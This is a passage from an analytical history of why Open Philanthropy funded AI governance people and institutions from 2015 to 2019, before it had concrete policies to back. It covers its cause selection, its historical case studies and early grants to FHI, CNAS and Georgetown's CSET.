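# Why Open Philanthropy funded AI governance institutions and people before it had policies to propose

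## The funder and the problem it faced

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a research and grantmaking organisation that advises wealthy donors on where their money can do the most good. Most of that money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The organisation began supporting work on the risks of artificial intelligence in 2015 and became a major early funder of AI governance, meaning the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how AI affects society. Examples include a law requiring developers to report accidents and a company's own rule about when to hold back a model. From about 2017 to 2021, Open Philanthropy spent its governance money mainly on think tanks, university centres, individual researchers, scholarships and advice for officials. Its staff believed that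 nobody yet knew which AI policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at a hedge fund, wanted to know whether clean water, sanitation or malaria nets would help the most people in Africa for a given sum. Karnofsky recalled in a podcast interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), that foundations told them little and some charities resented their questions. They left the fund and started GiveWell, which publishes detailed research on charities with strong evidence behind them.

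Tuna and Moskovitz had much the same question, and billions of dollars to give away over their lifetimes. They founded Good Ventures in 2011, and Tuna spent her first year as its president asking people for advice, according to Open Philanthropy's own history. Also in 2011, GiveWell and Good Ventures began working together as GiveWell Labs, a research effort open to any kind of giving. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and later dropped "Project" from its name. In a May 2017 talk transcribed by GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky said it had about 20 staff and had given over $100 million in 2016.

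Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion. It had also begun to work for other donors on a large scale, directing over $100 million of their money in 2024.

### How it chose causes

Experienced foundations often advise new donors to start from their own passions. Karnofsky thought the choice of cause might account for nearly all the good a philanthropist does, and Open Philanthropy spent a couple of years on that choice alone.

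Its staff compared causes on three criteria. Importance is the number of individuals a problem affects and how deeply it affects them. Neglectedness depends on how much money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar does more where few others give. Tractability is how much progress additional funding could help bring about. Lead poisoning, a later priority, does well on all three by Coefficient Giving's figures. It causes around a million deaths a year and drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic money before the organisation launched a fund for it. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the food safety authority acted on contaminated turmeric.

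In a quick first round of research, staff listed every global catastrophic risk they had heard of, from asteroids to pandemics. For each one, they talked to a couple of experts, read a couple of papers and entered ratings in a spreadsheet. The choice of causes also depended partly on hiring, because the organisation went into causes where it could find the right person to lead the work.

GiveWell wanted proven programmes, while Open Philanthropy was prepared to back projects that would probably fail, an approach it called hits-based giving and compared to venture capital. In the 2018 interview, Karnofsky gave the example of ten grants, each with a 90% chance of failing. Nine fail miserably, and the tenth succeeds on such a scale that it justifies all ten.

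The reasoning rests on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. In *Hits-based giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky (2016) compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, he counted them as equally promising. Ten risky grants would on average prevent as many deaths as ten safe ones, but if their outcomes were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35) that all ten risky grants failed. A funder who works this way has to tolerate long stretches of apparent failure.

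Karnofsky's historical models were the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research that set off the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick, who funded the early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such cases are cherry-picked. In the sum above, a failed grant is worth zero, but a policy grant that helps to pass a harmful law is worth less than zero. In AI policy, Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether a goal would do good or harm, a condition it called sign uncertainty.

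### AI under the three tests

Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, in 2015, went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was inviting research proposals on making AI safe and beneficial. A year later Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority and that senior staff would spend an unusually large share of their time on it.

His case began with importance. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term transformative AI, usually defined briefly as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of his examples was AI that could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. A system could qualify without having human-like consciousness, or even most human abilities. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years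 at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that it was at least 1%.

He admitted that others would find the estimate hard to check. He thought expert surveys mostly recorded off-the-cuff answers, and he relied more on long discussions with three fairly junior researchers who were also close friends: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now leads the AI company Anthropic. The estimate has still held up well. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that it had felt very bold in 2016 and that some of the organisation's early views now looked accurate or even conservative.

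Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, made the problem seem even more important. Karnofsky gave the example of a philanthropist living just before the Industrial Revolution, who might have done more good by helping that upheaval go well than by giving to the poor. Open Philanthropy placed its AI work in the longtermist part of its portfolio.

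When Karnofsky assessed how neglected the risks from AI were in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he counted only a few organisations focused on reducing them. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He knew of only one private funder similar in size to Open Philanthropy, Elon Musk, who was by then concentrating on OpenAI.

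Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He wrote that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile". He also saw few grants that were ready to make. He changed his mind because talks with researchers persuaded him that some technical problems were already worth working on, and because he believed that philanthropists are well placed to give steady support to growing fields and institutions, even when nobody can say what those will eventually be needed for.

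### Policy money without a policy

That belief mattered a great deal in governance, where there was no equivalent of a technical problem to solve. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grantmaking, described the difficulty in terms of intermediate goals, which are nearer aims that a funder pursues because they should improve the eventual outcome of transformative AI. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe is one candidate. A policy ask is more specific. It is a measure that an advocate wants a government or company to adopt, such as the proposal behind California's SB 53 that large AI developers should have to follow certain safety and security practices.

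In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations about the effects of such goals were still changing. He did favour some, such as more work on methods for gaining high confidence in the behaviour of advanced AI systems, and wider awareness of how hard such confidence is to get. But he did not claim to know the answer to even basic questions, such as whether tighter regulation would lower or raise the risk of catastrophe.

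By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had already given over $110 million to work on AI, including technical research, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Half of that was a single $55 million grant for a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The list of grants Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's 2020 post has 37 entries going back to 2015. By his rough guess, 22 went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those date from 2020.

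Open Philanthropy thought AI might be among the most important issues of the century, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on policy work while saying it did not know which policies to support. This was in tension with its own test of tractability, because a funder can't easily judge whether money will contribute to progress without knowing what progress would be.

Open Philanthropy responded with capacity-building, which means funding institutions, skills, careers and networks that people can use later, whatever policy turns out to be right. One example is a scholarship for a student who may be advising a senator ten years from now. In 2016 Karnofsky described backing groups for their leadership and mission, ahead of any immediate plan for impact, and noted that Open Philanthropy favoured the same approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy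 more bluntly in 2019 that if you fund great people in the field, things will probably go better than they otherwise would.

The answer is reasonable but hard to test. Karnofsky told Wiblin in 2018 that impact was much harder to point to in catastrophic risks than in farm animal welfare, where fast-food companies and grocers had made public pledges. With AI, he said, the organisation was happy if more people were doing safety research than before. A funder can easily count researchers, fellows and think tanks, but cannot tell from the count whether those people will favour good policies, or settle on any before the important decisions are made.

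### What counts as evidence of a motive

Open Philanthropy wrote more about its reasoning than most foundations do, but some of that material is stronger evidence than the rest. Official posts from the time of a decision are the strongest, especially when the writer also approved grants. Karnofsky's 2016 posts meet both conditions, since he and Tuna reviewed staff proposals.

Grant pages are good evidence of the date, the sum, the recipient and the purpose that the funder was willing to publish, but weaker evidence of its reasons. Staff made the case for a grant in an internal write-up, and once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea, other employees turned the write-up into a public version. Open Philanthropy adopted this arrangement so that nobody would avoid a grant because it was hard to explain to outsiders. From August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships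 between its staff and partner organisations. In its early years it had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this practice did not scale well as the organisation grew.

The personal views of staff count for more here than they would at most institutions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, explained that the organisation had designed its process to give major weight to the judgment of individual leaders and program officers, the specialists who run each cause. Under a guideline known as 50/40/10, Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to be convinced of the case for half of a program officer's grants, by value. For another 40%, they only had to see how they might be convinced if they knew more. The last 10% could go through on a short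 email unless someone spotted a serious problem. For some grants, the program officer's opinion may therefore be the closest thing to an institutional reason, though a personal post doesn't establish that anyone else at the organisation agreed with it.

People speak more freely in interviews, and each interview has a fixed date, but some are more independent of the funder than others. Good Ventures was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind the 2018 podcast, as Wiblin told his listeners. *Inside Philanthropy* covers foundations from the outside, but its account of Open Philanthropy's motives relied largely on what Muehlhauser told its reporter.

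In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that there were few obvious ways to improve matters in the early days, and that because of this uncertainty Open Philanthropy supported research, institutions and talent. Their recollection is weaker evidence of what people thought in 2018 than documents from the time. It appeared in a series also meant to attract new funders, and the passage they quoted to show the uncertainty comes from Muehlhauser's 2020 post, published a year after the Georgetown grant. Karnofsky's 2016 posts support part of their account. He already had doubts about tractability, thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, and planned fellowships and other "pipeline building" to increase the supply of knowledgeable people. Explaining why a particular think tank received a particular grant in 2018 would still require evidence from that year.

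## 2015–2018: fear of premature regulation and the search for a field to fund

When Karnofsky made AI a major priority in 2016, he thought new AI laws would probably do more harm than good, but he still wanted to fund policy work. How he reconciled these views helps explain why the grants that followed went to researchers and advisers who had no particular law in mind.

### The case against regulating early

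The argument began with the estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky thought a philanthropist should treat even a 20-year horizon as urgent because, in many of the past cases he knew of, funding had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when it supported the slow growth of organisations and fields.

He worried most about two kinds of catastrophe. In one, an authoritarian government, a terrorist group or someone else seeking power misuses AI, for instance to develop another very powerful technology. In the other, an AI system causes a global accident by pursuing a goal that its designers specified badly. He doubted that such an accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough. Technical research could help with accidents, while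 misuse and racing depended more on what governments and companies chose to do.

In 2016, though, he did not want governments to act yet. His impression was that "government regulation of AI today would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". He thought the systems of the time did a lot of good and posed few risks, so slowing them down would sacrifice some of those benefits for very little gain. Regulation might also drive research underground or abroad.

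He was wary even of raising the subject. He believed publicity about AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media stories, and that such stories made a bad law more likely. They could also turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against any discussion of risk. Open Philanthropy's money might make this worse, because people paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to attract as much attention to it as they could.

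Karnofsky still saw a case for policy work because he thought it was too late for silence to help. AI risk had received so much attention that premature regulation was already a real possibility. He was interested in institutions that could give thoughtful, credible public analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. He also wanted policy experts to work through different scenarios for transformative AI, consider how governments, companies and researchers should respond in each, and look for signs of which was becoming more likely. The experts could start with surveillance and drones.

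He planned his "pipeline building" with many possible futures in mind. He could not predict when transformative AI would come or what form it would take, but people who knew both machine learning and its risks in depth seemed likely to help in almost any case.

Karnofsky explained how a law might come too early, but not how it might come too late, although he estimated that transformative AI could arrive by 2036. He left the timing to the institutions he hoped to fund and set no conditions under which Open Philanthropy would start to favour regulation. He also worried only about incentives to call for drastic measures too soon, though a think tank that gets its access to officials by being moderate may be slow to call for them.

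Karnofsky and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations with AI and machine learning researchers they did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The researchers were good people to ask about the technology but less obviously the right people to ask about regulation, since it would have applied to them. Karnofsky himself also listed the danger that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be acting as an echo chamber.

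Karnofsky preferred institutions to campaigns before he became interested in AI. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, Karnofsky (2013) surveyed ways to turn money into influence, from election spending to academic research, and suspected that money had the most influence when it worked slowly and indirectly. One of his examples was the 2010 American health care reform. Advocacy groups and think tanks had worked out the basic plan years in advance and given it to presidential candidates.

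In the same post he gave two reasons to be wary of political fights. Intelligent opponents make success harder and less predictable, and a donor blinded by ideology can win and still do more harm than good. He had become more comfortable with politics because on some issues the side that well-informed, humane people would favour lacked money and organisation. American farm subsidies were his clearest case, since a well-organised industry benefits and the whole public pays. But in AI policy in 2016, Karnofsky could not point to an underfunded side that most informed people thought was right.

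### Bioethics, geriatrics and frozen bodies

Even without good policies to back, a donor could try to develop experts who might later find some. Open Philanthropy studied history to see whether this had worked before. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that he had read through a casebook of about a hundred philanthropic successes, each described in about two pages, and then paid historians to check some of the more interesting ones.

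Muehlhauser separately studied how donors had helped young fields grow. In *New Report on Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), he wrote that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

He examined the case of bioethics most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that the medical profession mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, with help from several foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second, which grew to 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three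 years.

When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready and had a large influence on early laws and rulings. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, estimated that the early funders spent only $10–20 million.

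This had an obvious appeal for a funder worried about AI, because a small group of people had thought hard about a problem before the authorities needed answers, and the authorities later used their work. But Muehlhauser thought the funders had been lucky, and he left open whether the change was good for medicine. The field had also faced little competition for authority over ethics. In Europe, where medical societies had kept that authority, bioethicists remained much less important, and money alone would not have changed that.

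American geriatrics was a slower and far more expensive example. From the early 1980s, the John A. Hartford Foundation focused almost entirely on medical care for old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, including for research, training centres and curricula. It also worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, to give schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, but he found it hard to judge how efficiently it had spent the money.

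He also looked at cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Both fields had barely grown. Their early advocates went to the popular media before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who resented it. According to one cryonicist, researchers who studied the freezing of living tissue changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out.

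Muehlhauser was unsure how much of this mattered, since the two fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. Karnofsky still took the warning seriously. In the 2018 interview, he described letting hype get ahead of the science as exactly the mistake he wanted to avoid in AI safety. This was another reason to keep quiet, separate from any concern about regulation.

### The conservative legal movement

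Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both turned to *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the Johns Hopkins political scientist Steven Teles, for a political precedent. Karnofsky and a colleague had already interviewed Teles about policy for GiveWell's *A Conversation with Steve Teles on June 12, 2013* (2013).

In Muehlhauser's account, conservative donors first tried to counter the liberal lawyers who dominated American law schools and public-interest law by funding conservative regional law firms, and this failed. The firms depended on local businesses, which tended to abandon their free-market principles when government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a scathing report on the effort for the Scaife Foundation. He urged donors to compete in the universities, move most of the work close to Washington, and put long-term ideas ahead of quick results. Many foundations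 took his advice.

Much of the later money went to groups that brought people together to talk. Law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s, and its debates and conferences produced a network of conservative lawyers that later helped staff courts and government agencies. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran economics seminars for judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The Olin Foundation and other conservative donors put a modest sum, at least $4.45 million, into the study of law and economics between 1985 and 1989.

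Teles concluded that successful political donors fund a variety of efforts and learn from the results. He also found that they accept vague goals that may take decades to reach, provided they trust the people in charge. Open Philanthropy already wanted to work much as Teles described. In 2018 Karnofsky cited Teles's book as evidence that donors can have more influence "upstream", where people argue about ideas, than in elections, where candidates have mostly made up their minds.

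Teles also warned against copying the Federalist Society, which had succeeded because it suited the particular weaknesses of conservatives in the 1980s. He thought a replica would fail in other conditions. He stressed that the society's network was a by-product. Judges went to Manne's seminars because the seminars were interesting. Donors who fund a network directly, without anything interesting to draw people in, may not get one.

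A bigger problem with the comparison is that the conservative donors knew which way they wanted the law to move. Their lawyers argued for years about legal doctrine and changed their minds more than once, but the movement still had the same liberal opponents. When one of its members became a judge, the donors could count it as progress. Open Philanthropy could not count an AI expert's government appointment the same way, because it did not know what it wanted that expert to recommend.

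Even the early failures look more successful when judged by their staff's later careers instead of their lawsuits. The Pacific Legal Foundation was one of the first regional firms, the kind that Horowitz criticised. According to HistPhil's *History of Philanthropy and Conservatism* (2018), the Reagan administration hired several lawyers from Pacific and its sister firms into important posts, where they argued with more traditional Republicans about property and regulation, and a more radical agenda gradually took shape. That supports funding people before settling on a policy. But such a test can be easy to pass, since almost any organisation will look worthwhile if some of its former staff go on to important jobs.

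### The missing failures

In a post on the record of policy philanthropy, Karnofsky (2013) asked whether there were convincing cases in which donors had helped to bring about a major policy change, and then how often such efforts succeeded. A casebook of successes can answer the first question, but answering the second also requires knowing about the failures.

The success rate matters a lot for hits-based giving. In Karnofsky's example, one success had to justify ten grants, but if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, that success has to justify a hundred. The casebook includes only successes, so it would look the same at either rate.

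Muehlhauser's study was better in this respect, because it included cryonics and nanotechnology and because he read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. But he chose his cases partly for their similarity to the young field of AI risk and partly for the quality of the sources, and historians don't usually write about fields that collapse early. It is therefore hard to estimate a success rate from his finding that the obvious methods "often work".

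He also thought the free-market ideas that triumphed under Thatcher and Reagan owed a great deal to luck, and even more to being good for big companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Donors whose ideas lacked such backers might follow the same plan and fail. Any effort that led to rules for AI companies would probably have the same disadvantage.

### Two imagined worlds

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the program officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI work, asked an audience to imagine two futures. In one, transformative AI comes as something of a surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about it. In the other, people have been doing that for a while in established fields where they criticise one another's work, and they include some of the best minds in policy and machine learning. Dewey thought things were much more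 likely to go well in the second future, so the plan was to build those fields.

He had a fair idea of how to fund technical research. Computer science departments already had people with the right skills, and Open Philanthropy could pay professors, support doctoral students and hold workshops. It had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

The policy side, which Dewey called AI strategy, was in a much worse state. It needed people who understood machine learning, geopolitics and the history of technology, and no academic discipline produced them. He said "we're not really sure how to build this field". Open Philanthropy's work there was scattered and experimental. It was funding the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford), talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few small grants to see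 who was productive.

When someone asked how this would prevent an arms race, Dewey said he did not want people inventing strategies in a panic at the last minute. Since nobody knew what to do, it made sense to develop experts who might work it out.

Another question from the audience was whether AI researchers should publish everything they find. Openness looks good if you mostly fear a small group gaining too much power, because it spreads the technology around, but it looks dangerous if you think a single hostile actor could do immense harm. Dewey thought that this kind of shallow analysis could not settle the matter and that somebody needed to study in detail how each scenario would play out. He also doubted that Open Philanthropy had any good way to slow AI down, and he was unsure whether doing so would help, since safety researchers needed fairly capable systems to work on.

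Miles Brundage, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, described much the same situation in June 2017. Asked about researchers' progress in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin 2017), he said they better understood what they wanted to avoid, such as an arms race, but were still at the stage of high-level principles and had nothing "super actionable". He worried that governments might make things worse if they took the lead and treated AI as a contest between nations. Open Philanthropy funded his institute, so his account is not fully independent, but it does show that others shared the funder's uncertainty.

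Brundage thought governments should employ some people who knew about AI, and he sketched an arrangement in which developers would accept safety monitoring in return for access to the latest discoveries or computing power. He said he had not fully worked it out, but a donor could have paid someone to develop it into a policy proposal.

By 2018 Karnofsky was describing field building as Open Philanthropy's core intervention in AI. Talking to Wiblin and Harris, he compared the political problem to the early Cold War, when a couple of countries were far ahead of everyone else in one branch of science. AI might give a few countries a similar lead, and he wanted people to make a career of working out what would happen then and what agreements might help. He conceded that this work could turn out to be silly. Open Philanthropy was advertising three specialist posts at the time, one of them for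 this kind of work on policy and international relations.

### Counting researchers

Dewey also had a practical reason for choosing field growth. You cannot run several experiments on the long-term future and see which turns out best, so a funder gets almost no feedback on whether it is helping. The size and quality of a field at least gave Open Philanthropy something to track. He added that growing the field was not certain to be the right strategy.

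A larger field leads to better decisions only if its members learn something true and useful and agree on it widely enough to be heard. Someone in power must then listen and make a better decision than they would have made otherwise.

The funder's own case studies show that the connection can be loose. Bioethicists gained great influence over hospitals and courts, and people still disagree about whether medicine is better for it. American environmentalists got one of their best legal tools almost by accident. Senator Henry Jackson conceived the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and according to Muehlhauser, the big environmental organisations played basically no part in writing or passing it. They noticed only later that its vague wording on environmental impact statements let them sue federal agencies, and the courts then read it broadly.

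This last example also offers some support for Dewey's view. The environmental organisations could use an opportunity they had not created because they already existed. A funder who expects surprises therefore has good reason to want capable people in place beforehand.

Dewey did not discuss how a policy field might do damage. He argued that the worst case for technical work was fairly harmless, since Open Philanthropy might build a field and then find that the problem was easier than it had feared. That reassurance does not apply to policy, where a larger field can persuade a government to do the wrong thing. Karnofsky had worried a year earlier that people funded to study misuse would attract attention and provoke bad laws. If he was right, growth in that field could be a sign that things were getting worse.

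In 2018 Karnofsky thought philanthropists generally had to wait between five and twenty years to see an impact, which made it harder to check whether their funding had worked. When Wiblin asked whether there was good evidence that changing the intellectual climate worked better than funding candidates, Karnofsky replied that it was "inherently incredibly hard to measure". He thought it would take a historian or an ethnographer to trace the effect, and in practice Open Philanthropy relied on the judgment of well-informed people.

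### The first grants

The first big recipient on the strategy side was the Future of Humanity Institute. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to the institute, which was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year. £1 million of the grant was to go into the institute's reserves and the rest towards junior staff. Academic grants are irregular, and larger reserves meant the institute could offer someone a job without first waiting to hear about a grant application.

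Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought highly of the institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and considered his book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He knew of no other group with a comparable record on such questions. He also saw the researchers' commitment to the values of effective altruism as a strength. That is understandable in a funder with the same outlook, but it did nothing to address Karnofsky's worry about being in an echo chamber.

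The institute was the best available candidate for work on AI strategy, but Open Philanthropy published substantial reservations about it. Much of its best work came from Bostrom, whose own work already had funding and who gave junior researchers fairly little guidance. Its researchers were philosophically minded and had seldom dealt with governments. The institute had somewhat limited technical knowledge of machine learning and relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.

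Open Philanthropy listed the questions it would later use to assess the grant: whom the institute had hired and what they had produced, what its most important research was, whether the reserves had been useful, how its collaborations with AI companies were going, and whether it had won other grants. These are sensible questions about a research centre, but none of them is about whether a government or a company had made a better decision.

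A much larger award followed, which Good Ventures dated to July 2018. Open Philanthropy lists it at $12,250,810 after several revisions. It covered biosecurity and other research as well as AI governance. Open Philanthropy said the biggest items included a training programme and money to attract and keep staff for biosecurity research and for the institute's Governance of AI program.

The first grants to a security think tank were far smaller. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security, which works on American defence and foreign policy, to support Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had drafted a manuscript on the dangers of advanced technology, including AI, biotechnology and cyberattacks. The grant was meant to fund him to revise and publish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials.

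Helen Toner investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy made it mainly because it broadly agreed with Danzig that security officials should spend more time on the risk of accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. His background also made them likely to listen to him. So even in 2017, when it had no law to propose, Open Philanthropy was not entirely neutral about outcomes, because it wanted security officials to worry more about these accidents.

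This is slightly at odds with Karnofsky's fear of attention. The most likely explanation is that a private speech to intelligence officers does not produce alarming headlines. However, Open Philanthropy did not give that explanation on the grant page, and worried officials can also regulate a technology badly or race to build it.

Danzig turned the manuscript into *Technology Roulette*, a report about the risk of losing control of advanced technologies. Open Philanthropy then renewed and enlarged his funding with a $400,352 grant, dated September 2018 on Good Ventures' page *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. The grant was meant to let him keep presenting his ideas to American officials and take them to security leaders abroad. The report was the only result of the first grant that Open Philanthropy mentioned.

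Together the two grants came to $660,352. The Georgetown center, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2019, received about 80 times as much.

Open Philanthropy also sought influence more directly. It made a major grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and received a board seat, which Karnofsky filled. He told Wiblin and Harris that if transformative AI seemed close, governments would probably turn to the leading laboratories for advice, so those laboratories' views on safety mattered. When Wiblin asked whether he had contributed usefully, Karnofsky said it would not be appropriate to separate his own part from OpenAI's work. When considering renewal, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was really focused on safety. If it was, Karnofsky did not care whether the grant had caused it. That approach may be gracious toward a partner, but it would not show Open Philanthropy whether board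 seats were worth the money.

### Disentanglement research

By the autumn of 2017, Open Philanthropy was paying people to think about AI policy but had not settled on a policy. Carrick Flynn, who recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason for working in this order. His *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) argued that the whole field was held up by the need for what he called disentanglement research. The EA Forum's *Disentanglement research* defines this as the work of sorting out ideas in an area so new that people have not yet settled its basic concepts, questions or methods.

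Flynn reasoned that the important questions about AI were tangled together. Whether researchers should publish their results, for example, depends on how an arms race would develop, which depends on how fast the technology moves and who has it. Lawyers and economists could do little with such problems until somebody broke them into questions that ordinary specialists could study. The answers would show which policies to pursue, and only then could large numbers of people start working for them.

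Until that happened, most policy work had to wait. Flynn did not know whether to want tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether companies should be strictly liable for AI accidents. He thought guessing wrong would do harm that was difficult to undo, because it is hard to lobby for a law and then, a few years later, for its opposite, and it is easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He made an exception for a few recommendations that seemed safe under almost any assumptions.

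Flynn advised most people who wanted to help to build their skills and get into influential positions, especially in the United States federal government. Once the direction became clear, they might have very little time to act. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were among those who commented on early drafts, though Flynn warned readers not to take this as endorsement. He has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

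The career profile *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* similarly advised readers to spend their first few years studying the issues, learning how government works and meeting people in the field. It advised against pushing for a specific proposal yet, because it was easy to make things worse by accident in such a complicated area.

One of Flynn's first readers thought the essay broadly correct but found its central idea unclear and asked for a simple example. That reader summarized the essay under the heading *AI policy is important, but we don't really know where to begin*. Another said that disentanglement research seemed to need disentangling itself, given how much of the argument rested on it.

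Flynn admitted that he had no idea what made people good at disentanglement research. He had tried it himself without success and had watched much cleverer people struggle. He could recognise good work when he saw it, and Bostrom was his model, but he could identify promising researchers only by whether they had already done it well. This is a problem for a funder, which can pay for more scholarships and research posts but cannot count on getting more researchers like Bostrom.

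Flynn also didn't explain how anyone would know when to stop waiting. There was no test for when the questions were clear enough, and nobody was responsible for announcing that they were. People can also learn about a policy by trying it on a small scale, as Teles's conservative donors did when they dropped one approach and took up another. Brundage's monitoring scheme might have been a candidate for such a trial, but someone would have had to write it out in detail to find out whether it was wrong.

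Flynn later moved to Washington and joined the kind of institution his advice had pointed to. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022) lists him as a research fellow at the Georgetown center.

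## 2019: a $55 million center at Georgetown

Flynn went to work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies what new technologies mean for national and international security. Open Philanthropy funded its launch with a five-year, $55 million grant dated January 2019. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described it as the largest AI grant the organisation had recommended in 2018. CSET could use a lot of money immediately, whereas he wrote that Open Philanthropy was inclined to hold money back for later longtermist work because fewer projects of that kind were ready to use it.

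### Matheny's idea

The concept came from CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, according to Inside Philanthropy. From 2015 to 2018 he ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023) lists a first degree in art history, then an MBA, a master's in public health and a doctorate in applied economics. Before IARPA he worked at places including Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank, and co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*.

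In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny said he wanted the new center, CSET, to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked as an official. He'd had to decide which technologies the United States should develop and which it should prepare to defend itself against. He usually had less data and analysis than he would have liked, because there was no time or he couldn't reach the right experts.

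Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that he and his colleagues had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice about AI policy over the previous couple of years. Matheny similarly told the *Washington Post* that there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply" (Anderson 2019, *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*). Both men had a stake in the project, but their claims had some outside support. In 2018 Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Matheny was one of its commissioners.

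The demand, though, was mostly for advice on subjects other than transformative AI. Matheny's examples were how the United States compared with other countries in talent, data and computing hardware, how far its AI workforce depended on foreign citizens, and how companies and universities could protect information from theft. His main worry about the AI systems of the time was that they were fragile, since someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could fool most of them. He thought they were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" than to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

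Open Philanthropy had become interested in AI because of other questions. It may have hoped that if the center helped officials with the questions they were already asking, they would trust it on harder ones later. That would fit what Open Philanthropy said about advice over the long run, but it did not give this as a reason for funding the center.

Matheny chose Georgetown for its School of Foreign Service, its many graduates in government and its location. CSET would start with about 15 staff in offices next to the Capitol and planned to grow to 35. It would focus on AI for its first two years because Matheny thought the supply of analysis had fallen furthest behind there.

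### The case for the grant

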